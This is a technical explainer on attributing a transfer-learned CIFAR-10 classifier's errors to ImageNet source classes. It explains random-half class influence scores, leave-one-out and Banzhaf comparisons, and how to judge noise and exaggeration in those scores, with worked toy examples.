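# Identifying source classes that cause errors in transfer-learned image classifiers

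## Transfer learning, and what it means for a source class to cause an error

Transfer learning trains a machine-learning model in two stages, first on a large dataset for one task and then on a usually smaller dataset for the intended task. It is used in radiology, autonomous driving, satellite imagery and other fields. For image classifiers, the first dataset is most often ImageNet, which has about 1.3 million photographs in 1,000 classes such as "ostrich", "fire engine" and "sorrel horse". A model that has already learned to distinguish those classes usually does better on a new set of classes than a model trained from scratch.

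The first stage can also have unwanted effects on the second. In *A Data-Based Perspective on Transfer Learning*, Jain, Salman and colleagues (2022) describe a photograph of a dog that their adapted models often label "horse". They suspect the ImageNet class "sorrel horse" (a sorrel is a reddish-brown horse). To say that this class caused the mistake, we need to define both the mistake and what it means to cause it, and neither definition is obvious.

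### The two training stages

The dog image comes from CIFAR-10, a dataset of 32-by-32-pixel photographs in ten classes, including "dog" and "horse". It has 50,000 training images and 10,000 test images. CIFAR-10 is the target task, and the dog image is one target example. ImageNet is the source dataset, and each of its 1,000 categories is a source class.

In the first stage, training starts from random weights and adjusts them, batch by batch, so that the neural network gives the correct ImageNet label a higher probability. Jain and colleagues train ResNet-18, a fairly small network, for 16 passes through the data. The result is the source model. The layers before the last one turn an image into a list of numbers, called its features. The last layer computes a weighted sum of the features for every class and converts the sums into probabilities that add up to one. Some features may track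 things a person would recognise, such as a brown coat, but training doesn't guarantee this.

The second stage throws the last layer away, since its 1,000 outputs are no use for ten classes, and puts a new one with random weights in its place. What happens next depends on the kind of transfer. In fixed-feature transfer, only the new layer learns from the target images and the other weights stay as they were. In full-network transfer, all the weights change. Either way the result is the downstream model. ("Fixed" is slightly loose. Jain and colleagues freeze the weights but let the network's batch-norm statistics, the running averages with which it rescales its internal signals, adjust to the target images.)

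The two methods give very different error counts. *Do Adversarially Robust ImageNet Models Transfer Better?* (Salman, Ilyas and colleagues, 2020) reports that ordinary ImageNet models reach 81.29% accuracy on CIFAR-10 with fixed features and 97.72% with full-network transfer, or roughly 1,870 wrong test images against 230. *Do Better ImageNet Models Transfer Better?* (Kornblith, Shlens and Le, 2018) compared 16 networks on 12 datasets and found that full-network transfer did better in 179 of the 192 combinations. The difference matters when attributing errors to source data, because with fixed features the new layer has to use the features learned from that data, while in full-network transfer 50,000 target images can overwrite them. Jain and colleagues did most of their analysis with fixed features, where the source data has more influence and, on these figures, there are about eight times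 as many mistakes to explain.

Zhang, Deng and colleagues (2020), in *A Survey on Negative Transfer*, define negative transfer as source data reducing performance on the target task. *Characterizing and Avoiding Negative Transfer* (2018) defines it relative to a particular source dataset, target dataset and learning algorithm. Results on CIFAR-10 show why the definition needs to include the algorithm. Jordan (2023), in *On the Variance of Neural Network Training with respect to Test Sets*, reached 94.42% on average with networks that never saw ImageNet, well above the 81% of fixed-feature transfer. This gap isn't evidence of negative transfer, because the two results come from different algorithms. Under the same algorithm, the network without ImageNet would be an untrained network with a new last layer, which would almost certainly do far worse than 81%. With full-network transfer, ImageNet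 as a whole rarely hurts. Kornblith and colleagues found it better than training from scratch in 189 of 192 combinations, though the benefit was tiny on two datasets of cars and aircraft (for one network on the cars, 93.3% with transfer against 92.7% from scratch).

A harmful source class has a much more local effect. Pretraining on ImageNet may greatly raise accuracy on CIFAR-10 even if one ImageNet class, such as "sorrel horse", causes the model to misclassify one image of a dog. Jain and colleagues find that "sorrel horse" is still among the classes most helpful to CIFAR-10 overall, presumably because CIFAR-10 includes horses.

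### Errors as frequencies

Two networks with the same design and training data will still disagree about some images, because they start from different random weights and see the images in a different order, with different random crops and flips. Jordan ran one CIFAR-10 recipe 60,000 times and changed only the random seed. Overall accuracy varied little, with a standard deviation of 0.15 percentage points, but results on some single images varied a lot. Only 36.2% of the networks classified test image 776 correctly, and 60.7% classified image 796 correctly, so about four in ten training runs produced a network that misclassifies image 796.

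So an error, for present purposes, is a frequency. If *h* is a network that one run of the recipe produces, the error rate on an image *x* with correct label *y* is

E_*h*[ 1{*h*(*x*) ≠ *y*} ],

the proportion of runs in which the network gives *x* a wrong label. Jain and colleagues present the dog this way, as the share of 20 runs in which the downstream model chooses each label. Twenty runs make for a coarse scale, in steps of five percentage points.

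A run that classifies the dog correctly is not necessarily better overall. Jordan found that errors on different images were close to independent. Of his networks, 21.83% classified both of the images above correctly, compared with the 21.97% expected under independence. But his networks were trained only on CIFAR-10, whereas in transfer learning both training stages introduce randomness. With fixed features, most of the variation probably comes from the source stage, because fitting one linear layer to given features has essentially one best solution. If so, refitting the last layer many times on a single source model would greatly understate the variation, and a fair comparison has to repeat the ImageNet training as well.

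*Distributional Training Data Attribution* (Mlodozeniec, Reid and colleagues, 2025) treats a training run as drawing one model from a distribution determined by the dataset. *Efficient and Accurate Causal Validation of Training Data Attribution* (2026) writes a model's output after training on a subset *S* as *F*(*S*) plus noise, where *F*(*S*) is the average output over training randomness. On this view, the effect of changing the training data is the resulting change in *F*(*S*).

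*MAGIC* (2025) points out that methods of this kind predict how a newly trained model would behave on average, not how one specific network would have behaved with different data. They therefore may not explain why a single deployed model classified a particular dog image as "horse". Including "sorrel horse" in the source data could make that error more frequent across training runs, even though this particular network would have made the error without that class.

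### Cause as a counterfactual

The usual starting point is the philosopher David Lewis's 1973 account of causation. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Counterfactual Theories of Causation* (2001) explains that, on this account, the effect would not have happened without the cause. Lewis later adapted the account to processes that involve chance. An event *e* depends causally on *c* if *e* would have been much less likely without *c*. "Sorrel horse" is then a cause of the dog error if a much smaller share of downstream models would have called the dog a horse had the class been absent from ImageNet. The experimenter decides how much smaller the share must be.

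"Absent" also needs a definition. Li, Zhao and colleagues (2026) argue in *Which Influence Are We Estimating?* that a claim about influence is incomplete without the behaviour at issue, the intervention on the data, and the training process that follows the intervention. For the dog, the behaviour might be the probability of "dog" or the frequency of the label "horse". The intervention is to delete every sorrel-horse photograph (one could also give them less weight), and the process is to retrain the source model from random weights and then adapt it again. These choices can change the results. In a small classifier of clothing images, where Li and colleagues could compute the quantities accurately, ranking training images by their effect on the model's loss gave a markedly different order from ranking them by their effect on its raw score for the label. The effect of a single training step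 was nearly uncorrelated with the estimated effect of letting the model settle at a new optimum.

Deleting a class also removes about 1,300 images from the source dataset and leaves the source model with one fewer category to distinguish from the rest. The counterfactual measures the combined effect of these changes.

Redundancy is a harder problem. A class can contribute to an error even if removing it alone makes no difference, because other classes can take its place. In the encyclopedia's example, two assassins aim at a dictator. One fires, and the other holds back only because he sees her do it. Her shot kills the dictator, who would have died even if she had not fired. ImageNet has many similarly redundant classes. It includes more than 100 dog breeds, and Jain and colleagues expected that removing one breed might change almost nothing, while removing all of them might change the features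 a good deal. They therefore remove random collections of classes at once.

Jain and colleagues expect removing a class from the training set to have a more measurable effect than removing a single image, because a class embodies a whole concept and concepts drive the formation of features. They offer this as an intuition, and it is a sensible one, since the effect of one photograph among more than a million is likely to disappear in the run-to-run variation. In *Integrated Influence*, Yang, Gu and Sun (2025) object on similar grounds to methods that perturb one training sample at a time, which in their view overlook the collective influence of the training set. Scoring classes also took less computation. Jain and colleagues trained 7,540 source models to score classes and 71,828 to score individual images.

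Scoring whole classes loses detail about individual images. In an experiment that scored single images, one ImageNet picture of a flying lawnmower hurt predictions on a similarly shaped CIFAR-10 airplane. A score for the whole "lawnmower" class would average that picture's effect with those of hundreds of pictures of ordinary lawnmowers on lawns.

### Three claims that are easy to run together

"Sorrel horse causes the dog error" might mean that the class lowers the probability of the label "dog". The evidence for this is class influence, the average difference in the downstream model's output between runs whose source data included the class and runs whose source data did not. A class with a negative score is called negatively influential for that image. Such a class can lower the probability of the correct label without changing the model's prediction. Suppose, with invented numbers, that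 the class lowers the probability of "dog" from 0.90 to 0.75. The model still labels the image correctly. If the probability instead falls from 0.30 to 0.20 and "horse" is above 0.5 in both cases, the model is wrong with or without the class.

Someone who wants to fix the model cares about a different claim, that removing the class repairs the error. Testing it requires retraining on ImageNet without "sorrel horse", adapting the model again, and comparing the labels over repeated runs with those of models that had all 1,000 classes. Influence scores cannot replace this test because they average over source datasets that lack many other classes as well. When the other 999 classes are present, one of them may have the same effect as the missing class. Removing the sorrel horses may also remove something that helped the network classify dogs. Since the error is a frequency, repair is a matter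 of degree. If removal lowers the share of runs that mislabel a dog from 80% to 60%, the error is less frequent, but most runs still label the dog a horse.

The most interesting claim, and the hardest to support, is that the model misuses a particular feature that it learned from the class. Jain and colleagues write only that the model "may be misusing a feature". The network might have learned to detect reddish-brown coats from sorrel horses and misclassified the dog because it has one, but neither a negative influence score nor a successful repair would show that the coat was responsible rather than the pose or the background. Retraining without a class can shift every feature in the network, so the repair might come from a feature that has nothing to do with horses. To show misuse, one would have to locate the feature, show that the dog activates it, and show that changing it alone changes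 the label.

### Errors with other causes

Many misclassifications are not caused by a source class. Sometimes the model is right and the label is wrong. Northcutt, Athalye and Mueller (2021), in *Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks*, had people check 275 suspicious CIFAR-10 test images and confirmed 54 label errors, 0.54% of the test set. The five checkers reached no majority on what 32 of those 54 images showed, plausibly because the images are only 32 by 32 pixels. Any classifier can get a blurred or ambiguous image wrong. Guo (2026), in *Hard or Mislabeled?*, puts the share of label errors at 0.8% by counting images whose label differs from the most common of about 50 human votes.

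Eighty wrong labels could account for at most about 4% of the errors in fixed-feature transfer, but up to a third of those in full-network transfer. Wrong labels are also more common among the images that models most persistently get wrong, which are the images someone looking for a source class to blame would pick. Of the ImageNet validation images that all 66 of Guo's supervised classifiers got wrong, 61% had a wrong label, compared with 11.1% of all the images. Checking the label against the image before looking for a source class takes little effort.

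The target training set may also cause errors. CIFAR-10 has 5,000 training images per class, so a general shortage is unlikely, although an unusual breed or pose may still be rare. Another common target task, classifying 102 kinds of flower, has only 2,040 training images, about 20 per kind.

Transfer errors can also depend on how the source model was trained. Salman and colleagues also tested ImageNet models trained for adversarial robustness, meaning that small deliberate changes to an image should not alter the prediction. Fixed-feature accuracy on CIFAR-10 rose from 81.29% to 95.50%, eliminating roughly three quarters of the errors, although the source data still contained the same 1,000 classes, including "sorrel horse". That class could still be a cause, since an error can depend on the source data and the training method together, and changing either might prevent it. But even if removing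 a class corrects the dog's classification, that class need not be the only cause of the error, or the most useful one to act on.

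## Measuring a class's influence by retraining on random halves of the source classes

Jain and colleagues use something close to a randomised trial to find which of ImageNet's 1,000 classes make the dog photograph harder to classify. They draw 500 classes at random, train a source model on those classes alone, adapt it to CIFAR-10, and record the probability that the downstream model assigns to the correct label of each test image. After thousands of runs, they compare those that included "sorrel horse" with those that did not, and do the same for each of the other 999 classes.

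Because each run's classes are drawn at random, runs with a given class and runs without it should differ, apart from chance, only in ways that follow from including the class. One such difference is the number of other classes. Every run has exactly 500 classes, so a run with "sorrel horse" has 499 others and a run without it has 500. The score therefore compares the class with whichever class takes its place, which affects how to read a negative score.

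### From random halves to a score

For each run, Jain and colleagues draw 500 source classes, which contain about 650,000 photographs. They train the ResNet-18 on these photographs in batches of 1,024 and adapt it to CIFAR-10, usually with fixed features. For each test image *t*, they record the softmax probability of the correct label, *f*(*t*; *S*), where *S* is the set of source classes in the run.

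They repeat this 7,540 times with a new draw each time. The influence of class *C* on image *t* is

Infl[*C* → *t*] = E[ *f*(*t*; *S*) | *C* in *S* ] − E[ *f*(*t*; *S*) | *C* not in *S* ],

the average probability of the correct label over runs that had the class, minus the average over runs that lacked it. Each average comes from roughly 3,770 runs, so the estimate has some sampling error.

The same 7,540 models provide a score for every pair of an ImageNet class and a CIFAR-10 test image, or ten million scores. The subtraction itself takes a few seconds on one GPU. Averaging the scores over many images gives a coarser ranking of the source classes. For CIFAR-10's birds, the classes with the highest averages include "ostrich" and "bustard". For the whole test set, "tailed frog" is near the top, and "bookshop" and "jigsaw puzzle" are near the bottom.

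Training the source models takes nearly all the compute. One model takes about 30 minutes on a V100, an Nvidia data-centre GPU from 2017, so 7,540 models take about 3,770 GPU-hours. Jain and colleagues put the whole process, including adaptation, at less than 20 days on eight V100s. They train the source models only once and adapt them to each of the 11 target tasks they study. They report that 1,000 models, which take slightly over two and a half days on the same GPUs, still give meaningful influences, although the full number works best. Each model needs little compute because the network is small and the training run is short. The same recipe on all of ImageNet takes about an hour and reaches roughly 63% accuracy. If a source model took a week to train, even 1,000 runs would be impractical.

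### Why not remove one class at a time

The leave-one-out method instead removes one class at a time and retrains the model. It can show whether removing a particular class repairs an error, but it is a slow way to find classes that might be responsible, because a model trained without "sorrel horse" can't be used to score "ostrich". With random halves, every model is used to score every class.

Feldman and Zhang (2020) proposed the random-subset estimator for this reason in *What Neural Networks Memorize and Why*, to score single training images. Scoring *n* items with a standard deviation of σ takes on the order of *n*/σ² training runs with leave-one-out, but only on the order of 1/σ² with random subsets, regardless of *n*. For ImageNet's 1,000 classes, even 20 leave-one-out runs per class would require 20,000 models, each trained on about twice as much data as a random half. Matching the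 3,770 random-half runs that lack each class would require 3.77 million leave-one-out models.

Leave-one-out can also give unstable rankings. Wang and Jia (2022), in *Data Banzhaf*, scored 20 CIFAR-10 training images this way five times, changing only the random seed, and found an average rank correlation of about 0.001 between the runs. The effect of removing a whole class should be easier to detect than the effect of removing a single image.

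Jain and colleagues emphasise redundancy among source classes, such as the dog breeds, as a reason to use random halves rather than leave-one-out. As a smaller, invented example, suppose that "sorrel horse" and "zebra" can each lower the probability of "dog" from 0.8 to 0.4, and that having both lowers it no further. If all the other classes are present, removing either one changes nothing because the other is still there, so leave-one-out gives both a score of zero. With random halves, every run that has "sorrel horse" gives 0.4. Runs without it have "zebra" about half the time, so they average 0.6. The influence of "sorrel horse" is therefore −0.2, and the same is true of "zebra".

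Random halves work less well for the dog breeds themselves. If 100 of the 1,000 classes are breeds, a random half contains about 50 of them, and nearly every run has between 35 and 65, so no run comes close to removing all the dogs from ImageNet. A breed's score therefore reflects what it adds when about 50 other breeds are present, which may be very little. The method works much better for a class with one substitute, because the substitute is missing from about half of the runs. If a class has ten substitutes, all ten are missing from only about one run in a thousand.

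Smaller subsets would leave out larger groups. *Datamodels* (Ilyas, Park and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a typical picture of a plane against a blue sky. If the random subsets are large, almost all of them contain enough similar planes that no single training image appears to matter. If the subsets are small, they sometimes omit whole groups of planes, and each group's effect is divided among its images. However, small subsets make it harder to isolate the few training images on which an unusual picture depends. Feldman and Zhang used 70% of the data because larger subsets bring the score closer to the leave-one-out value. Halves use the models most efficiently, since the two groups of runs are then equally large. No fraction is correct for every purpose, and the same class could have a noticeably different influence if the subsets held 100 classes or 900.

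### A worked example with four classes

With four source classes and subsets of two, we can list every possible subset. Suppose the classes are Horse, Cat, Dog and Truck, and the target example is the photograph of the dog. The probabilities below are invented.

| Source classes | Probability of "dog" |
|---|---|
| Horse, Cat | 0.30 |
| Horse, Dog | 0.55 |
| Horse, Truck | 0.25 |
| Cat, Dog | 0.80 |
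| Cat, Truck | 0.50 |
| Dog, Truck | 0.70 |

The three pairs that include Horse average (0.30 + 0.55 + 0.25) / 3 = 0.37. The three that do not include it average (0.80 + 0.50 + 0.70) / 3 = 0.67. The influence of Horse is the difference, −0.30. The same calculation for every class gives:

| Class | Average with the class | Average without it | Influence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Horse | 0.37 | 0.67 | −0.30 |
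| Cat | 0.53 | 0.50 | +0.03 |
| Dog | 0.68 | 0.35 | +0.33 |
| Truck | 0.48 | 0.55 | −0.07 |

Horse is the most likely cause of the error. Truck also has a small negative score, but that doesn't show that truck images slightly hurt the classifier's prediction for the dog.

### Worse than the average replacement

Apart from rounding, the four influences sum to zero whatever the six probabilities are. For example, the pair of Horse and Cat has a probability of 0.30. The calculation adds a third of this number to each of the influences of Horse and Cat and subtracts the same amount from each of those of Dog and Truck. These four contributions cancel, as do those from every other pair.

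If every possible subset of *s* classes is used, the influences of all the classes sum to zero, whatever the outputs are. This follows from a counting argument that is not taken from any of the papers discussed here. Suppose there are *K* classes and *M* possible subsets. Each class is in *Ms*/*K* of the subsets and absent from *M*(*K* − *s*)/*K*. In the sum of the influences, the output for a given subset is added once for each of its *s* classes, divided by *Ms*/*K* each time, which gives *K*/*M* times the output. It is also subtracted once for each of the *K* − *s* absent classes, divided by *M*(*K* − *s*)/*K* each time, which gives the same amount, so the two cancel. A related fact appears as a step in a proof by Ilyas and colleagues. If each item is coded as +1 when it is in a half-size subset and −1 when it is not, the codes for every subset sum to zero. With 7,540 random draws, the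 number of runs per class varies slightly, so the sum of the influences is only close to zero.

Some classes must therefore have negative influence on an image unless every class has exactly zero influence, so finding such classes is not, on its own, evidence that any class does harm.

The influence of class *C* equals the average difference between having *C* in a random half and replacing it with a random class from those left out. This holds because the replacement is equally likely to produce any of the halves without *C*. In the example, replacing Horse in the pair Horse and Cat gives Cat and Dog (0.80) or Cat and Truck (0.50), an average of 0.65, which is 0.35 more than the 0.30 with Horse. The average gain is 0.20 for Horse and Dog and 0.35 for Horse and Truck, so the average over the three pairs is 0.30.

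If the output is linear in the classes, one can compare this with the effect of simply adding the class. Suppose that

*f*(*t*; *S*) = *b* + the sum of *w*_*D* over the classes *D* in *S*,

where *b* is a constant and *w*_*D* is the amount by which including class *D* changes the output. In runs that include *C*, each other class is present with probability (*s* − 1)/(*K* − 1). In runs that do not, each is present with probability *s*/(*K* − 1), because one more place is free. Subtracting the two averages gives

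Infl[*C* → *t*] = *w*_*C* − (the sum of *w*_*D* over all *D* other than *C*) / (*K* − 1).

The influence of *C* is its own weight minus the mean weight of the other classes, and the subset size has dropped out. To see how misleading the sign can be, give all four classes in the toy example positive weights, so that adding any of them makes "dog" more probable:

| Class | Change from adding the class | Influence, using pairs |
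|---|---|---|
| Horse | +0.02 | −0.15 |
| Cat | +0.10 | −0.04 |
| Dog | +0.30 | +0.23 |
| Truck | +0.10 | −0.04 |

Three of the four classes now have negative influence, although none of them does any harm. Each is less useful than the average of the other three, because Dog raises that average.

More runs on random halves wouldn't resolve this. Adding the same amount *a* to every weight and subtracting *sa* from the constant *b* leaves the predicted output unchanged for every subset of size *s*. Runs on halves alone therefore can't show whether every source class helps or half of them do harm. Telling these cases apart requires varying the number of classes between runs.

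One way to vary it is to toss a coin for each class separately. The other classes then have the same distribution whether or not the run includes *C*, so nothing takes the place of *C* when it is absent. The difference in means becomes

(1 / 2^(*K* − 1)) × the sum of [ *f*(*t*; *S* with *C* added) − *f*(*t*; *S*) ] over all sets *S* of the other classes.

This is the Banzhaf value, which in cooperative game theory measures how much a player adds to a coalition, averaged over all the coalitions the player could join. In the linear example it equals the class's weight, so Horse would score +0.02 instead of −0.15. Wang and Jia use it to value training data by its effect on a model's overall accuracy, and they estimate it the same way, by subtracting one average from another. On the 20 images for which leave-one-out rankings were unrelated from run to run, rankings by Banzhaf value had an average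 correlation of about 0.86 between runs.

Feldman and Zhang connect their score on half-size subsets with the Shapley value, but the average they describe, over a uniformly random subset of the other items, is the Banzhaf value as Wang and Jia define it. The Shapley value is a better-known measure from the same theory. It gives equal total weight to every subset size, so very small and very large subsets count for much more than they do in the Banzhaf value.

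With ImageNet's 1,000 classes, the comparison with a replacement probably matters little for the strongest scores. If the linear formula held from 500 classes to 1,000, adding the second 500 would change the probability by 500 times the mean weight, on average over the random halves. A probability cannot change by more than 1, so the mean weight would have to lie between −0.002 and +0.002. Adding a class with an influence of −0.05 on the dog image would therefore still make "dog" less probable. The formula is unlikely to hold exactly, since redundant classes add less and less as the dataset grows, but a strongly negative score on a single image is hard to explain by the comparison alone.

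A weak negative score does not by itself show that a class does harm, and a score averaged over 10,000 images may well be weak. Jain and colleagues write that a negative influence suggests that the class hurts the model's performance on the target example. For "bookshop" and CIFAR-10 as a whole, however, the score alone supports only the claim that bookshops are less useful than a typical ImageNet class, which would be unsurprising because CIFAR-10 consists of animals and vehicles. Testing whether bookshops do harm requires removing the class without replacing it.

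### Which wrong label the class favours

Jain and colleagues define influence using only the probability of the correct label. If "sorrel horse" has a negative influence on the dog photograph, the probability of "dog" is lower in the runs that included that class, but the lost probability could have gone to "horse", to "deer", or in small amounts to all nine wrong labels. The explanation of the dog photograph's error involves one particular confusion, which the published score doesn't identify.

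To measure a push towards "horse", one can apply the same formula to a different output, the probability of "horse". This requires no new training, since each downstream model already computes all ten probabilities for every image. Suppose the six toy models give "horse" a probability of 0.60 for Horse and Cat, 0.35 for Horse and Dog, 0.50 for Horse and Truck, 0.05 for Cat and Dog, 0.10 for Cat and Truck, and 0.10 for Dog and Truck. Whatever remains goes to the other eight labels. The influences are then:

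| Class | On "dog" | On "horse" | On the other eight labels together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Horse | −0.30 | +0.40 | −0.10 |
| Cat | +0.03 | −0.07 | +0.03 |
| Dog | +0.33 | −0.23 | −0.10 |
| Truck | −0.07 | −0.10 | +0.17 |

Each row sums to zero, again apart from rounding, because the ten probabilities in any run add up to one. The columns sum to zero because all the subsets have the same size.

Horse and Truck both have negative influence on "dog", but only Horse makes "horse" more probable. Truck makes "horse" less probable too, and shifts the probability to other labels. Someone who wanted to stop the model from calling this dog a horse and looked only at the first column might remove Truck, which on these numbers would be more likely to make the confusion worse. In a real case, a class is a much stronger candidate for the cause of a specific error if its influence is clearly negative on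 the correct label and clearly positive on the label the model wrongly chooses.

### Other outputs, and regression instead of subtraction

Jain and colleagues also tried the formula with three other outputs in place of the probability of the correct label. The first is correctness, which is 1 if the model labels the image correctly and 0 if it doesn't. The second is the raw margin, which is the last layer's sum for the correct class minus its largest sum for any wrong class. The third is the same margin computed from the probabilities.

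These outputs can respond differently to the same change in a model. Correctness doesn't change when the probability falls but the predicted label stays the same, yet a fall from 0.51 to 0.49 may change it from correct to incorrect. The raw margin is sensitive to changes in models that are already confident. With only two labels, a rise in probability from 0.98 to 0.99 increases the margin by about 0.7, while a rise from 0.50 to 0.51 increases it by only 0.04.

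The choice of output made little difference in practice. Jain and colleagues ranked the ImageNet classes by their overall influence on CIFAR-10 under each of the four outputs, removed the highest or lowest classes, retrained, and compared the accuracies over two runs. Removing the most negative classes helped most when the ranking used the probability of the correct label, so they adopted that output. They also used the influences to predict the average output of models they had left out of the calculation, and again the choice of output had no consistent effect across the target datasets.

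This is a little surprising, because Ilyas and colleagues found a large effect when they scored single training images. With 100,000 models, switching from correctness to the raw margin raised the rank correlation between predicted and actual outputs from 0.053 to 0.213. Discarding the model's confidence probably hurt their estimates more because they had 50,000 images to score, and so only two models per image, while Jain and colleagues had seven or eight models per class.

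Jain and colleagues also tried replacing the subtraction with a regression. A datamodel, as Ilyas and colleagues define it, predicts a model's output from a list of ones and zeros that records which training items were included. Here the list has one entry for each of the 1,000 source classes. The prediction is a constant plus the weights of the included classes, and each class's weight is its score. Jain and colleagues fitted the weights with ridge regression, which minimises the squared prediction error plus a penalty on the squared size of the weights.

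A potential advantage of regression is that it can correct for chance imbalances between classes. In a finite number of random draws, the runs with "sorrel horse" will by chance also have "zebra" slightly more or less often than the runs without it. Jain and colleagues compared regression with simple subtraction by removing classes from the top or bottom of each ranking, over five runs. The results were close, with subtraction doing marginally better. They used subtraction for the rest of their work on classes, but found datamodels more effective for individual images.

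The close agreement is expected, because Ilyas and colleagues prove that as the number of models trained on random halves grows, the weights from ordinary least-squares regression approach a fixed multiple of the differences in means. Ridge regression also compares a class with its replacement. When all subsets have the same size, many sets of weights fit the data equally well, because adding the same amount to every weight can be offset by adjusting the constant. If the penalty does not apply to the constant, ridge regression chooses the weights that average zero. A class with a negative weight is then below the average of all the classes, much as a class with negative influence is below the average of the others.

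These comparisons all concern the ranking of classes for an entire target dataset, such as CIFAR-10. Averaging over thousands of images could hide large differences between outputs on individual images, like those in Li and colleagues' clothing classifier. For a single photograph, it would therefore be sensible to compute the influence under two or three outputs before suspecting a particular class. The models already exist, and each extra calculation takes seconds.

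## How much of a measured influence is noise

If Jain and colleagues drew new random halves and trained another 7,540 models, every measured influence would change slightly. A class with no effect on the prediction for the dog photograph might score slightly above zero in one experiment and slightly below zero in the next. Before attributing the error to "sorrel horse", we need to know how large a score can arise by chance.

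For a single image, training randomness can outweigh the effect of the training data. *Efficient and Accurate Causal Validation of Training Data Attribution* separates the two by training a small network on 300 random halves of CIFAR-10's training set, 40 times on each half. For the median test image, the variance between runs on the same half was 3.43 times the variance due to the choice of half. The ratio was only 0.19 for a language model that started every run from the same pretrained weights. Class influence is probably closer to the CIFAR-10 case, because every run trains a new source model from random weights. However, removing a whole class should have a stronger effect than removing random images.

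### Three checks on the averaged scores

Jain and colleagues check their estimates in three ways, each using influences averaged over all of a target task's test images, such as the 10,000 in CIFAR-10.

The first is the bootstrap, which estimates how much a result would vary between experiments by resampling the data from one experiment. Each of 500 rounds draws *N* models at random with replacement from the original *N*, so that some count more than once and others not at all, and recomputes the influences. The spread is the standard deviation of each class's 500 scores, averaged over the 1,000 classes. For CIFAR-10 with fixed features, it fell as *N* grew and roughly levelled off by 7,000 models.

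A curve like this looks flat towards the right even while noise remains, because the standard error of a difference between two averages shrinks in proportion to 1/√*N*, where *N* is the number of models. Going from 1,000 models to 2,000 cuts it by 29%, while going from 6,000 to 7,000 cuts it by only 7%. Halving the noise that remains at 7,540 models would take about 30,000 models in total.

Jain and colleagues also test whether influences computed from up to 6,000 models predict the average output of the remaining 1,540. They predict each held-out model's output by summing the influences of its 500 classes, then use a rank correlation to compare the predicted order of the models with the actual order. Holding models out matters because the influences partly fit random variation in the runs used to compute them. When Ilyas and colleagues scored individual training images by differences in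 means, the scores separated correct from incorrect predictions clearly better on the subsets used to compute them than on new subsets. In the transfer experiments, the correlation on held-out models rose with the number of models used to compute the influences for every target dataset, and was still rising at 6,000.

Even perfect influences would not give a correlation of 1, because each held-out output includes the noise of the single training run that produced it. If λ is the ratio of training-noise variance to data variance, and each prediction is compared with the average of *R* runs, noise reduces an ordinary correlation by a factor of √(1 + λ/*R*). With λ = 3.43, perfect predictions would have a correlation of only 0.48 with single runs and 0.77 with averages of five. λ may be quite different for outputs averaged over a whole transfer task. *Efficient and Accurate Causal Validation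 of Training Data Attribution* shows that two runs per held-out subset are enough to estimate the noise and correct for it.

The last check estimates how many of the top-ranked classes are there by luck. Jain and colleagues invent 1,000 "knockoff" classes that contain no images, and randomly label 500 of them as included in each run, matching the number of real classes. The knockoffs cannot affect any model, so their measured influences are pure noise. Jain and colleagues then rank all 2,000 real and knockoff classes together and calculate the proportion of knockoffs among the 100 with the highest positive influence. A proportion of 0.5 means the ranking is no better than chance. The proportion generally fell as they added models, and it had not levelled off at 6,000.

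This proportion somewhat understates the share of real classes that are in the top 100 by luck. If 20 of the top 100 are fakes, up to about 20 of the 80 real classes may also be there by luck, which is a quarter rather than a fifth. Jain and colleagues note that their procedure departs from the usual way of controlling false discoveries, and that it is only approximately valid because fixing the number of classes per run makes the entries depend on one another.

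### The standard error for one image

An average over 10,000 images varies much less across runs than the output on one image, because much of the noise cancels. Suppose the standard deviation across runs is 0.01 for the average probability of the correct label and 0.3 for the probability of "dog" on our photograph. The noise in the photograph's influences is then 30 times as large as the noise in the averaged influences. The averaged effects are usually smaller too, but the scores for a single photograph could still be very noisy even if all three checks gave good results.

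The knockoff check also covers only positive influences. To diagnose an error, we need a reliable negative score for one image, and none of the three checks directly measures how reliable such a score is.

With *m* models, half of which include the class, the standard error of its influence is about 2σ/√*m*, where σ is the standard deviation of the output across runs. For example, if σ is 0.3, the standard error is about 0.007 with 7,540 models and 0.019 with 1,000. The largest possible σ for a probability is 0.5, which occurs when half the runs give the label a probability of 0 and the other half give it 1. Feldman and Zhang prove a looser bound that needs no assumption about σ. Applied to random halves, it limits the typical error to about 0.023 with 7,540 models and 0.063 with 1,000.

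An influence of −0.02 from 7,540 models would be nearly three standard errors below zero, which is fairly convincing if someone suspected "sorrel horse" before looking at any scores. But people normally use influences to find a class to suspect, which means looking through many scores for the lowest.

### Searching through ten million scores

If no ImageNet class had any real effect on any CIFAR-10 image and the noise followed a normal distribution, we would still expect about one of the 10 million scores to be more than 5.2 standard errors below zero. For a search of the 1,000 classes on one chosen image, the corresponding figure is 3.1 standard errors. With σ = 0.3, that gives:

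| | 1,000 models | 7,540 models |
|---|---|---|
| Standard error of one influence | 0.019 | 0.007 |
| Lowest score expected by chance, one image | −0.059 | −0.021 |
| Lowest score expected by chance, all pairs | −0.10 | −0.036 |

So a score of −0.05 computed from 7,540 models would stand out among all 10 million pairs, but the same score from 1,000 models would be unremarkable even in a search of a single image's classes. Jain and colleagues consider 1,000 models still enough for meaningful influences. They may well be right when the goal is to rank classes by their effect on a whole task, but diagnosing one photograph requires estimates with much less noise.

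The thresholds are approximate because the same runs score every image, so the 10 million errors are not independent, and because σ varies between images. For images on which the runs disagree most, σ is close to 0.5, and chance could produce a score of −0.06 even with 7,540 models. Images that the model often, but not always, gets wrong tend to be of this kind, and someone debugging the model is likely to choose them. Dividing each score by its own standard error, which can be calculated from the existing runs, is therefore better than applying one cutoff to every image.

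### Why the lowest scores are exaggerated

Even when a class has a real effect, its score is likely to be exaggerated if we picked the class because its score was the lowest in a long list. Each score is the true influence plus an error, and a class is more likely to have the lowest score if its error is negative.

Suppose the true influences of the 1,000 classes on the dog image follow a normal distribution around zero with a standard deviation of 0.007, about the same as the noise from 7,540 models. On average, half of a measured influence is then real, so a class with a measured influence of −0.03 has an expected true influence of −0.015. With 1,000 models, the real share is about 12%, and a measured influence of −0.06 has an expected true value of about −0.007. The exaggeration would be smaller if a few classes had much larger effects than the rest, which seems plausible for an image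 with one obvious confusion.

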